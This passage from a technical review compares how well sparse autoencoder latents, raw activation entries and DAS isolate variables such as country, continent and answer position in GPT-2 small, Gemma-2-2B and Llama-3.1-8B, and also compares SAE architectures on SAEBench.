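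SAEBench adds the SAE's reconstruction error back for SCR and TPP, so any change in a probe's accuracy comes from the zeroed latents. It leaves the error out for RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues found that including it lowered the cause score and often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. This is probably because the error from the base prompt contains some information about Paris that the SAE failed to capture, so adding it back restores facts about France that the mask cannot remove.

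If the reconstruction error is left out, poor reconstruction can directly lower a RAVEL score. Huang and colleagues had warned that the test becomes less faithful to the original model as an SAE's reconstruction loss increases. Chaudhary and Geiger therefore also measured how accurately GPT-2 small predicted facts about cities when they replaced the activation with its reconstruction and changed nothing else. In some cases, the model could no longer predict most of these facts, even before they swapped any latents.

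Mueller and colleagues add the base prompt's reconstruction error back in all their SAE experiments. An SAE that separates attributes well but reconstructs badly can therefore score higher on MIB's version of RAVEL than on SAEBench's. However, information left in the error lowers an SAE's score only in MIB.

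## Country and continent in GPT-2 small, layer by layer

In September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger published an early test of whether SAE latents are better than the raw entries of the activation vector for changing one fact and leaving a related one alone. They tried to change the country GPT-2 small gives for a city without changing the continent, or vice versa. They ran the test at each of the model's 12 layers, using SAEs that other groups had released.

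### An SAE baseline in Llama2-7B

Seven months earlier, Huang and colleagues had included their own SAE in the original RAVEL experiments. It had 16,384 latents, and they trained it on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. It scored 48.6% on unseen entities and 46.8% on unseen prompt templates, compared with 52.2% and 49.8% for a mask over the raw entries and 56.5% and 57.3% for ordinary DAS.

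A score of 48.6% is about what an intervention with no effect would get, since Llama2-7B answered 94% to 97% of the prompts correctly without any intervention. Most of the results for cities also suggest that the intervention had little effect. When the target was a city's language, the SAE scored 91.8% on isolation and only 5.0% on cause. For continent, it scored 82.5% and 15.2%. Country was the exception, with a cause score of 70.0%, but isolation fell to 40.4%, so the intervention usually changed the other attributes too. Multi-task DAS had a similar cause score for country (65.6%) and about twice the isolation score (82.7%).

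Huang and colleagues used the model's answers to choose among raw entries but not among latents, so the comparison wasn't quite fair to the SAE, whose lower score could come from how they selected latents. Chaudhary and Geiger removed this difference in selection by training the same kind of mask for every set of features.

### Forty cities and four kinds of SAE

GPT-2 small has limited knowledge of geography, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five worked examples before each question, starting with "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada." They kept only cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent the model then named correctly. That left 40 cities, compared with the 800 that Huang and colleagues used for Llama2-7B. Pairing the 40 cities gave 3,200 interventions, half targeting the country and half the continent, which they split into 70% for training, 10% for validation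 and 20% for testing. Each intervention replaced the residual stream vector at the city's token after one of the 12 transformer blocks.

The SAEs came from three sources:

- Joseph Bloom's SAEs have the basic ReLU design with an L1 penalty. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, describes their release.
- OpenAI's are the TopK SAEs of Gao and colleagues.
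- Two come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained them "end to end", which means to preserve the model's output rather than to copy the activation. One of the two also had to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals. They exist for layers 1, 5 and 9 only.

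### Scores at layers 1 and 5

The table gives the disentanglement scores in percent. "Country" means the intervention should change the country and keep the continent, and "continent" means the reverse.

| | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Raw entries ("neurons") | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI (TopK) | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
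| Bloom (ReLU) | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo, end-to-end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39–40 |
| Apollo, end-to-end plus later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 39–40 |

Only the OpenAI SAE did as well as the raw entries, and no SAE came near DAS. With about 320 test interventions per target, sampling error alone is one or two points, so the small differences between the OpenAI SAE and the raw entries mean little.

Scores of about 70 are also less impressive than they look. At layer 1, the model almost always gave the right country but gave the right continent only about half the time, whichever mask was used. The country mask swapped 89% of the raw entries, and the country changed correctly 96% of the time while the continent stayed the same only 46% of the time. The continent mask swapped just 12% of the entries, keeping the country 97% of the time and producing the right continent 48% of the time.

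A mask can achieve much of this without separating the two facts. Suppose 20 of the 40 cities were in Europe, 12 in North America and 8 in Asia. The two cities in a pair would then share a continent $(20^2+12^2+8^2)/1600 = 38\%$ of the time. Swapping the whole vector would change the country on every pair and "keep" the continent on 38% of them, for a score of 69. With the continent as the target, changing nothing would also score 69. These city counts are invented, but with counts like these, a score in the low 70s could reflect very little disentanglement. The OpenAI SAE followed the same pattern as the raw entries, with 95% on country and 51% on continent when the country was the target.

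DAS separated country from continent, getting both right more than 90% of the time. Chaudhary and Geiger take this as evidence that GPT-2 small stores the two facts in separate linear subspaces. However, the test pairs used the same 40 cities as the training pairs. Chaudhary and Geiger chose this split to give the SAEs the best chance, but it also helps DAS, and probably helps it more. DAS learns a rotation of 768 dimensions, which has 294,528 free parameters, plenty to fit 40 cities one by one, while the mask used with the SAEs can only switch existing features on or off.

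Huang and colleagues found that a linear probe at layer 7 of Llama2-7B predicted the birth year of Nobel laureates with 100% accuracy for people in its training data and 1% for other people. The DAS scores in GPT-2 small show that directions separating country from continent exist for these 40 cities, but they are weaker evidence that the same directions would work for a new city. The true gap between the SAEs and the best general solution may therefore be smaller than 20 points.

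### The curve across the layers

DAS scored about 95 in the first seven layers and then declined. The raw entries and the OpenAI SAE stayed around 70. The Bloom and Apollo SAEs scored below the raw entries at every layer where Chaudhary and Geiger tested them.

They attribute the decline of DAS after layer 7 to knowledge about the city moving away from the city's token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) had traced this movement in two larger models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. In prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple, early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Attention heads in the middle and upper layers then extract the requested fact and write it to the final position, where the model produces its answer. When Geva and colleagues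 stopped the final position from attending to the subject in those layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

Attention copies information without erasing it. Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 words were related to the subject. The share kept rising through the layers, to nearly 50%. So in a late layer the city's token may still encode the country, but swapping that information has little effect because attention has already copied it to the final position.

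After the last block of GPT-2 small, an intervention at the city's token cannot affect the answer, because no attention layer remains to carry its effect to other tokens. The reconstruction results confirm this. The table gives the model's accuracy on the country-intervention prompts with an SAE reconstruction at the city's token and no swap.

| Layer | OpenAI: squared error | OpenAI: correct answers | Bloom: squared error | Bloom: correct answers |
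|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 95% | 551 | 56% |
| 5 | 644 | 88% | 937 | 77% |
| 7 | 1,219 | 79% | 4,641 | 88% |
| 9 | 2,305 | 91% | 27,878 | 67% |
| 10 | 3,297 | 97% | 532,813 | 23% |
| 11 | 4,834 | 100% | 846,887 | 100% |

At layer 11, the Bloom SAE has by far its largest error, yet the model still answers every question correctly. With the OpenAI SAE, accuracy rises from 79% to 100% between layers 7 and 11 while the squared error quadruples. Residual stream vectors usually grow longer with depth, so errors at different layers aren't strictly comparable. Still, accuracy rises because the model depends less on the vector the SAE reconstructs, not because the SAE is better.

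The score at each layer depends on both the quality of the SAE and where the model stores the information. Even a flat curve can be misleading. The OpenAI SAE stays at about 70 while DAS declines, so the gap between them narrows in the later layers even though the SAE is no better. Comparing an SAE with DAS at the same layer helps as long as DAS still scores well there. Where DAS has dropped close to the score of an empty intervention, the test can't be used to distinguish a good SAE from a bad one.

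Early layers pose a different problem, because the model may not yet have computed the facts. In Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues found that country features from early layers failed on unseen cities, even with multi-task DAS. The cause score became fairly high at layer 8, and isolation then rose from 0.5 to 0.8 by layer 16, which had the best disentanglement score of the 32 layers. GPT-2 small shows no such rise for DAS, perhaps because its test cities were not new. Huang and colleagues used layer 16 for all their city results, so their SAE baseline comes from a layer that suited the task. They also intervened only at the last token of each name, and note that a model can spread an attribute over several tokens or layers. Chaudhary and Geiger's single-token city names avoid part of this problem, though facts can still move to the words after the name.

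### Reconstruction damage and the score

For the Bloom SAEs, the disentanglement score rises and falls with reconstruction quality. With the country as the target, accuracy after plain reconstruction rose from 56% at layer 1 to 77% at layer 5, and the disentanglement score rose from 43 to 64. An intervention with no effect would score about 50, so much of the failure at layer 1 must come from knowledge lost in reconstruction.

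The link doesn't hold for the Apollo SAEs, so good reconstruction of the facts doesn't guarantee that the latents separate them. At layer 5, the model answered 83% to 84% of the country prompts correctly with the Apollo reconstructions, more than with Bloom's, but the Apollo SAEs scored 44 and Bloom's scored 64. From layer 1 to layer 5, accuracy with the plain end-to-end SAE rose from 67% to 84% while its score fell from 54 to 44.

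The layer 1 results for Apollo's other SAE are hard to reconcile. With this SAE's reconstruction, the model answered only 1% of the country prompts and none of the continent prompts correctly. But when Chaudhary and Geiger used the same SAE to change the continent, the model still gave the city's original country 82% of the time. A trained mask might repair a little of the reconstruction's damage by mixing latents from two cities, but hardly that much. One of the figures may be wrong, so these results deserve less weight than the others.

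Bloom's release post reports that the model's loss, about 3.3 when intact, stayed below 3.6 with any of the reconstructions in place. That increase is noticeable, but it doesn't suggest that the model would fail to recall half of its city facts. The average may hide the damage, since a few specific facts have little effect on loss over ordinary text. A mismatch in layers is another possible cause. Neuronpedia's *2-RES-JB*, a catalogue page for Bloom's layer 2 SAE, lists the input to block 2 as its training site, whereas Chaudhary and Geiger intervened on the output of each block. If they matched SAEs to layers by number alone, they applied each Bloom SAE one block away from where it was trained. Their paper doesn't describe how they matched them.

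### What else differs between the SAEs

Chaudhary and Geiger note that the best SAE in their test also had the more advanced TopK architecture, and cautiously suggest that the scores track improvements in SAE design. The evidence for this is thin, because the SAEs differ in much more than architecture. Bloom's have 24,576 latents and were trained on 300 million tokens, according to their download page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*. Apollo's have 46,080 latents and were trained on about 410 million tokens. OpenAI released one version with about 32,000 latents and another with 131,072 (listed on Neuronpedia as *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*), and Chaudhary and Geiger don't specify which one they used. The OpenAI SAE's advantage could come from TopK, a larger dictionary or better training.

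Sparsity also varies, even within one release. On web text like their training data, Bloom's SAEs have an L0 of about 15 at layer 1 and about 59 at layer 7, so his layer 5 SAE probably has more active latents than his layer 1 SAE. This may explain some of the improvement from layer 1 to layer 5.

The choice of facts also limits these results. A city's country determines its continent, so every successful intervention across continents leaves the model with an impossible combination, such as a city in Japan that is also in Europe. More loosely connected attributes might be easier to separate. Huang and colleagues found large differences between pairs of attributes in Llama2-7B, and results for a single pair, in a model that can recall the facts for 40 suitable cities, are not enough to show how SAEs perform in general.

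## Causal variables across the layers of Gemma and Llama

The GPT-2 experiments covered one pair of facts in a weak model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues applies the same kind of trained mask to two stronger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some of its variables are again facts about cities, and others are intermediate steps in a computation, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. The SAEs come from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

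### Answer position and answer token

One of the benchmark's questions is "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with the choices A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that a model first works out the position of the right choice, here 4, and then looks up the label at that position, here "D". Their causal model has one variable for the position and one for the answer token.

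A source prompt can separate the two by asking the same question but listing brown first and labeling the choices K, M, P and T. Its answer position is 1 and its answer token is "K". If an intervention moves only the position into the base prompt, the model should answer "A", the label of the first choice there. If it moves only the answer token, the model should answer "K", which isn't one of the base prompt's labels.

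In the benchmark's pairs, the source changes the position, the letters, or both. If these three kinds of pairs count equally, an intervention with no effect scores 0% on the answer token and 33% on position, because the position stays the same when only the letters change. Copying the source's finished answer also scores 33% on position, but 100% on the answer token. A method that intervenes late enough can therefore score perfectly on the answer token without separating position from letters.

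Mueller and colleagues used a small synthetic set of questions about the colours of objects, in which the prompt contains the answer, and ARC (Easy), a set of grade-school science questions. Gemma answers 100% of the colour questions and 79% of the science questions correctly, while Llama answers 92% and 93%. The researchers left out pairs where the model got either prompt wrong.

At each layer, they intervened on the residual stream at two places, the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct choice, and kept the better result. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over all layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Like SAE latents, they are found without labels.

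| | Whole vector | Raw entries, masked | Principal components, masked | SAE latents, masked | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC (Easy)** | | | | | |
| Gemma, answer token | 63 (100) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 88 (94) |
| Gemma, position | 43 (74) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
| Llama, answer token | 68 (100) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Llama, position | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
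| **Colour questions** | | | | | |
| Gemma, answer token | 61 (100) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) |
| Gemma, position | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
| Llama, answer token | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Llama, position | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |

SAE latents score below the raw entries in every row, by 6 to 14 points when averaged across layers. Principal components do about as well as raw entries on ARC but much worse on the colour questions. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the colour set has too few training questions, about 100.

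### The layer mean and the best layer

The best-layer score shows whether a method can find the variable anywhere in the model. The mean score shows how well the method does across all layers, including those where the variable may not yet exist or may already have moved elsewhere.

For the answer token, the best-layer score barely tests disentanglement, since swapping the whole vector scores 100 in all four rows. Position is harder, since swapping the whole vector never scores above 77, and its mean of 43 to 47 is not far above the 33 that either doing nothing or copying the answer would score.

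The layer plots for Gemma show that information about the position moves in the middle layers from the letter of the correct choice to the last token of the prompt. The answer token can be found there only in later layers, after the position information has arrived. The causal model predicts this order. A method has to examine both places, because it would miss the position in the early layers if it examined only the last token.

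A large gap between the mean and best scores across layers can come from the model or from the features, and DAS helps to tell which. On ARC with Gemma, DAS averages 88 on the answer token and peaks at 94, so linear directions for this variable exist at most depths. SAE latents average 70 and peak at 89. If half the layers reached 89, the other half would average only 51. The SAEs therefore fail to capture the variable well at some layers where DAS finds it.

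The comparison between SAE latents and raw entries can change depending on whether the best-layer score or the mean across layers is reported. On the colour questions with Llama, SAE latents nearly match the raw entries at the best layer (99 against 100) but trail by 6 points on the mean. For position with Gemma, the gap is larger at the best layer (19 points) than on the mean (12 points).

The best-layer figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the highest of 26 or 32 results, and each of those results is already the better of two token positions. Each test split of the colour set has only 50 questions. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error for one layer and one kind of pair is about 6 points, so part of the best layer's lead may be due to chance. This matters less for ARC, which has 1,188 questions in each test split.

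### Why a mask over latents can lose to the whole vector

At the best layer, SAE latents score below the whole-vector swap in all eight rows. This is odd, because the mask can select every latent. A mask that selects every raw entry is a whole-vector swap, and on the answer token such masks do score 99 or 100.

The reconstruction error accounts for at least part of the difference. MIB adds the base prompt's error back, so with $x_b$ and $x_s$ for the base and source activations and $e_b$ and $e_s$ for their errors, swapping every latent gives

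$$x' = x_b + W_{\text{dec}}(f_s - f_b) = x_s + (e_b - e_s)$$

The result is the source activation with the base prompt's error instead of its own. If that error contains part of the answer "D", it will still make the model more likely to answer "D", whatever the mask selects.

Training the mask may be the other part of the explanation. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 entries, and each has some value on every token, so every example helps train every number in the mask. An SAE mask has at least 16,384 numbers, and a latent that is inactive on both prompts gets no gradient from that pair. If a latent fires only when the answer is labelled "Q", and "Q" never labels the right answer in training, its mask value stays at its starting point, so whether the latent is swapped or kept at test time is more or less accidental. Feature splitting would make this worse by spreading a variable over more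 such latents.

The masks had about 40 updates on the colour questions (8 passes over 300 examples in batches of 64) and many more on ARC, about 375 for Gemma and 560 for Llama. Yet the gap between the SAEs and the raw entries is about the same on ARC for Gemma and wider for Llama, which suggests that too little training is not the main problem. This is only a rough check, because ARC is also the harder and more varied task. Swapping all the latents at once would separate the effect of the error from that of the mask.

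### Carrying the one

The addition task tests for a carry variable, which the model may not have. Replacing the carry in $17+25$ with the carry from $30+47$ should change the answer from 42 to 32.

If the pairs designed to change the carry all resemble $17+75$ and $11+71$, an intervention with no effect would score about 25%, and one that copies the source's answer would score about 50%. A convincing result has to be well above 50%.

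There are two published sets of results for Gemma. One is in the conference version of the benchmark paper, and the other is in the baseline table of *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark.

| | Gemma, conference paper | Gemma, shared task | Llama, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 27 (34) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
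| Raw entries, masked | 42 (56) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components, masked | 39 (56) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents, masked | 42 (56) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| DAS | 56 (69) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

In the shared-task figures, SAE latents beat DAS by 9 points at the best layer, which would be the benchmark's only clear win for an SAE over DAS. In the conference figures, DAS leads by 13 points. Neither paper explains the difference, so the apparent win deserves little weight. SAE latents and raw entries score within a point of each other in both sets of figures.

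Mueller and colleagues find only weak evidence of a carry variable. The models may not use one, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't isolate. In Llama, the weak signal appears at the last token in the middle layers. Gemma is poorly suited to this test because it gets only 65% of the additions right and reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. SAE latents score at most 56 on either model, little more than copying the answer could achieve. Since there may be no carry variable to find, a low score or a tie with the raw entries is weak evidence about an SAE's quality.

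### Cities, countries and languages

Before filtering, Gemma answered 70.5% of the city prompts in MIB's version of RAVEL correctly, and Llama answered 66.5%. Half of the source prompts are about a different attribute from the base prompt. The rest are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city but contain no question.

| | Whole vector | Raw entries, masked | SAE latents, masked | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
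| Gemma, continent | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) |
| Gemma, country | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) |
| Gemma, language | 45 (56) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 62 (70) |
| Llama, continent | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| Llama, country | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Llama, language | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |

SAE latents come closer to the raw entries on this task as a whole than on any other. Their mean score is 1 to 4 points lower, though for continent and language in Gemma it is a point higher at the best layer. But changing nothing already scores about 50. For country in Gemma, the SAE latents average 49, the same as swapping the whole vector. Changing nothing scores higher for continent, as it did in GPT-2 small, because many pairs of cities are on the same continent.

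Even DAS scores only 67 on country at its best layer in Gemma, so the model or the linear method limits the score to well below 100. Karvonen and colleagues' reference score of 0.87 for the same model came from an easier selection of prompts and a different set of attributes.

The layer plots for country in Gemma again compare only DAS and the whole vector. DAS reaches high accuracy in layers 18 and 19 when the source prompt asks about another attribute. The whole-vector swap fails at the last token in late layers because it copies the answer already computed for the source prompt's question. For example, the model might reply "Japanese" when asked for the country of Paris. Accuracy is generally lower with Wikipedia sentences as sources. DAS improves from the early to the middle layers, where a usable signal appears at the last token of the city's name.

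### Are SAE latents no better than raw entries?

Mueller and colleagues reach that conclusion in their abstract, and their data are, if anything, less favorable to the SAEs. The three tables allow 16 comparisons between masked latents and masked raw entries, using the conference figures for Gemma's additions. On the layer mean, the latents never lead, tie once, and trail by about 7 points on average. At the best layer, they lead twice, by one point each time.

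How far this extends to SAEs in general is less certain. The description of the method names the two SAE collections but gives no widths. In Google's *Gemma Scope*, only the 16k and 65k dictionaries cover all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, so if Mueller and colleagues used one width throughout, it was one of those two. Because they used a single SAE per layer, we can't tell from their results whether another width or L0 would have closed the gap. We also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the model, because Gemma Scope consists of JumpReLU SAEs, while Llama Scope's were trained as TopK SAEs and then converted to JumpReLU.

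Mueller and colleagues also trained the masks without penalizing the number of features selected, so a score of 70 could come from 20 latents or from 5,000. Many researchers would prefer 20 latents that a person can name to 1,000 raw entries that nobody can, even if the latents scored slightly lower. The benchmark doesn't measure this benefit, which is the main reason for using an SAE. It measures whether a set of features contains a subset that carries one variable, and by that standard the latents have no advantage.

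For the answer token, DAS could also use half the dimensions of the residual stream, and its lead over SAE latents is smallest at the best layer, where even swapping the whole vector succeeds. The comparison is more informative for position, where DAS had only 16 dimensions and still beat SAE latents by 17 to 28 points at the best layer. These variables have compact linear representations, but the SAEs' latents don't align with them closely enough for an on/off mask to isolate them.

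### Later methods on the same tasks

The 2025 shared task was open to new SAEs, but no one entered one in this part. The only team to enter submitted two variants of DAS that add nonlinear functions to the training procedure. Arad and colleagues report large gains on RAVEL with Llama, where the simpler variant averaged 70 on country, against 58 for ordinary DAS, and 84 on continent, against 75. The gains were small on the colour questions, and there were none on addition with Llama (a mean of 53 against 54, with the same best layer).

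If these results hold up, they raise the upper reference for SAEs. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, because it learns to compute the variable itself. They call for more controls before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about Llama.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) challenges SAEs more directly. Its method also learns features without labels, but it divides activation space into as many as 32,000 regions and describes each activation by its region's centre plus an offset along 10 directions specific to that region. It therefore doesn't assume that each concept is a single direction with the same meaning everywhere. On MIB's localization tasks, the method beat large SAEs. It also beat trained masks, which rely on supervision, on 5 of 8 tasks across Gemma and Llama.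 It was often competitive with DAS.

If so, a lack of labels can't be the whole reason the SAEs fall short. Perhaps a variable such as "continent" occupies a curved or many-dimensional region that an SAE has to cover with many latents. But Shafran and colleagues trained their models at only two layers of each network, about one third and two thirds of the way through, so their result doesn't extend to the layer means above.

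*PLOT* (2026) reran the colour questions on Gemma with five random seeds, comparing DAS with masks over raw entries, principal components and SAE latents. Full DAS was again the most accurate. The paper also introduces a faster way to find the right layer before training DAS there. This method reached an accuracy of 0.875 in 25 minutes, about 20 times faster than running DAS at every layer. For variables this localised, a full layer sweep spends much of its time on layers that a quicker search could rule out.

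## Seven architectures compared at one layer

The SAEs in the GPT-2 and MIB experiments differed in training data, width and sparsity as well as architecture, so those scores can't show which architecture is best. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to allow a comparison of architectures. They trained over 200 SAEs and kept everything except architecture, width and sparsity the same within each model.

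### Equal training for every design

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with seven architectures (ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal and Matryoshka) on one middle layer in each of two models, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained each architecture at three widths and six L0 targets from 20 to 640. Every SAE learned from the same 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large public text collection, in the same order and with the same learning rate and batch size.

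Shared settings, such as the learning rate, might suit BatchTopK better than a gated SAE, so small differences between architectures could come from tuning. The cleanest comparison is between BatchTopK and Matryoshka, because SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs choose their active latents by the BatchTopK rule and differ only in the nested loss.

### Scores with 65k latents

At L0 values of about 40 to 200, Matryoshka had the best scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP, ReLU had the worst, and the other five architectures fell in between. Karvonen and colleagues present these results as plots. The closest source of exact numbers is *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). They retrained four of the seven architectures with SAEBench's code and settings, but on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The table gives their scores for 65k dictionaries at layer 12 of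 Gemma-2-2B after training on 500 million tokens. SCR and TPP use 20 zeroed latents.

| | L0 | RAVEL | SCR | TPP | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 107 | 0.573 | 0.146 | 0.007 | 0.52 |
| ReLU | 220 | 0.580 | 0.182 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 81 | 0.584 | 0.261 | 0.019 | 0.25 |
| BatchTopK | 162 | 0.619 | 0.202 | 0.060 | 0.08 |
| JumpReLU | 83 | 0.582 | 0.255 | 0.022 | 0.27 |
| JumpReLU | 167 | 0.630 | 0.231 | 0.053 | 0.13 |
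| Matryoshka | 80 | 0.607 | 0.433 | 0.091 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka | 160 | 0.624 | 0.352 | 0.151 | 0.01 |

The last column comes from SAEBench's first-letter spelling test. It measures how much of a concept, such as "starts with S", is carried by other latents in place of the main ones, so lower is better.

**RAVEL** scores differ little between architectures. At an L0 of about 80, Matryoshka leads by 0.023, and at about 160 JumpReLU is slightly ahead. Retraining the same SAE can shift the score by a similar amount. Vafaii and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.009 across five training seeds for one SAE at this layer, so the difference between two SAEs would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Matryoshka's lead at an L0 of 80 is probably real, because it also appears in the versions that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 25 and 50 million tokens. But every score in the table is much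 closer to 0.5, the score for changing nothing, than to the supervised reference of 0.87.

The ReLU rows show why RAVEL scores should be compared at matched sparsity. Ghosh and colleagues' least sparse ReLU SAE scored 0.683, higher than any score in the table, but it used 1,924 latents per token to describe a vector with 2,304 entries.

Matryoshka has a large lead on **SCR**. At an L0 of about 80, zeroing 20 of its latents closes 43% of the gap between the biased probe and the oracle probe, compared with 26% for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The ReLU SAEs stay between 15% and 18% at every sparsity Ghosh and colleagues tried. Karvonen and colleagues put the margins of hierarchical designs on SCR and absorption at 30–40%. Matryoshka's relative lead over BatchTopK in the table is larger, about 66% at an L0 of 80, perhaps because the training text differed or because single SAEs vary by chance.

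**TPP** has the widest relative gaps between architectures. Matryoshka scores more than four times as high as BatchTopK and JumpReLU at the lower L0, and about two and a half times as high at the higher one. The absolute scores are low, given that an ideal SAE would score almost 0.5. In the ReLU SAEs, zeroing a class's 20 latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by only about one percentage point more than it lowers the accuracy of the other classes' probes.

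Karvonen and colleagues found that the differences between architectures stayed consistent when they zeroed 5 to 50 latents, but not when they zeroed 500.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU are close on all three scores, as expected, since a trained BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with a single shared threshold. Karvonen and colleagues don't give an overall order for the five middle designs, and the order depends on the measure. P-anneal, for example, had less absorption than gated but worse reconstruction. With gaps this small, a single run of each design would be weak evidence for preferring one of the five.

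### Where the lead disappears

Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the other architectures. This fits the idea that it works by preventing absorption. An SAE that can use many latents per token gains less by merging "mammal" into "pig", so Matryoshka's nested loss has less to correct. In the table, BatchTopK's absorption falls from 0.25 to 0.08 as L0 doubles, while Matryoshka's is close to zero in both rows. Matryoshka's lead also depends on width. Karvonen and colleagues say on SAEBench's web page that it is clearest at 65k and may be absent in smaller dictionaries.

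Matryoshka's SCR lead doesn't appear in Pythia-160M at all. In Ghosh and colleagues' retraining, which used layer 6 of that model instead of layer 8, Matryoshka had the lowest SCR scores of the four architectures. These are their 65k results at the sparser of the two settings for each design, with the sparsest ReLU SAE for comparison:

| | L0 | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 408 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
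| BatchTopK | 268 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| JumpReLU | 322 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Matryoshka | 279 | −0.15 | 0.23 |

The target L0 for the last three was 80, so these SAEs were much denser in the evaluation than intended. That alone would put them outside the range where Matryoshka leads in Gemma. A negative SCR means that zeroing lowered the probe's accuracy. The scores are also erratic. The Matryoshka SAE scored 0.12 when trained on 5 million tokens, −0.26 on 25 million and −0.09 on 50 million.

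Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the model. SCR depends on the model having robust representations of concepts such as professions and demographics, which are likely to be weaker in a small model. If Pythia-160M doesn't represent gender and profession separately, no SAE can remove one and keep the other.

The TPP scores seem to contradict this, because they are higher in Pythia than in Gemma and also depend on professions. However, Karvonen and colleagues found higher TPP scores in a randomly initialised Pythia-1B than in the trained one, so a high TPP score isn't good evidence that a model represents the concepts well. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Comparing the architectures at the same L0, on models of several sizes from one family, would be one way to test it.

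### The Matryoshka paper's own tests

Bussmann and colleagues reported the same SCR and TPP lead when they introduced Matryoshka SAEs, but their result isn't independent confirmation. They compared their SAEs with SAEBench's six baseline architectures, using its tests and the same training data, and the two papers share authors. Ghosh and colleagues' retraining is better evidence that the result can be repeated, though it too relies on SAEBench's code.

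The Matryoshka paper examines the latents more closely. The full dictionary had 65,536 latents, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 inside it. At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka's absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent on average to capture a first letter, rather than the three BatchTopK needed. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

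In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for each name, but it kept a general one that covered both. That general latent is more useful for removing gender from a classifier, as in SCR, than the one that no longer fires on the names.

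Matryoshka latents also overlap less. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions to see how well a few shared components could rebuild them. In dictionaries of about 37,000 latents, these components explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions but only 42% in Matryoshka's. This suggests that fewer Matryoshka latents combine separate concepts, such as "red" and "triangle".

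Matryoshka showed no advantage in a model trained only on chess games, where researchers can check latents against the true state of the board. It did about as well as ReLU, P-anneal, gated and TopK at L0 values up to 150, and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model's vectors have only 512 entries, so an L0 of 150 is a large share of its capacity. Another possible reason is that facts such as "there is a knight on f3" form less of a hierarchy than concepts in language, so nesting would help little.

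### Does nesting work by keeping general latents whole?

Karvonen and colleagues think that nesting keeps general latents whole, and that scores are higher because these latents stay whole.

The evidence for the first part is strong. It includes the absorption results, Bussmann and colleagues' toy data, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger test on artificial data with known features. In that test, Matryoshka's latents matched the true features best, even though its reconstruction was poor. Its quality dropped at low L0, apparently because many latents had died. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were again about equal.

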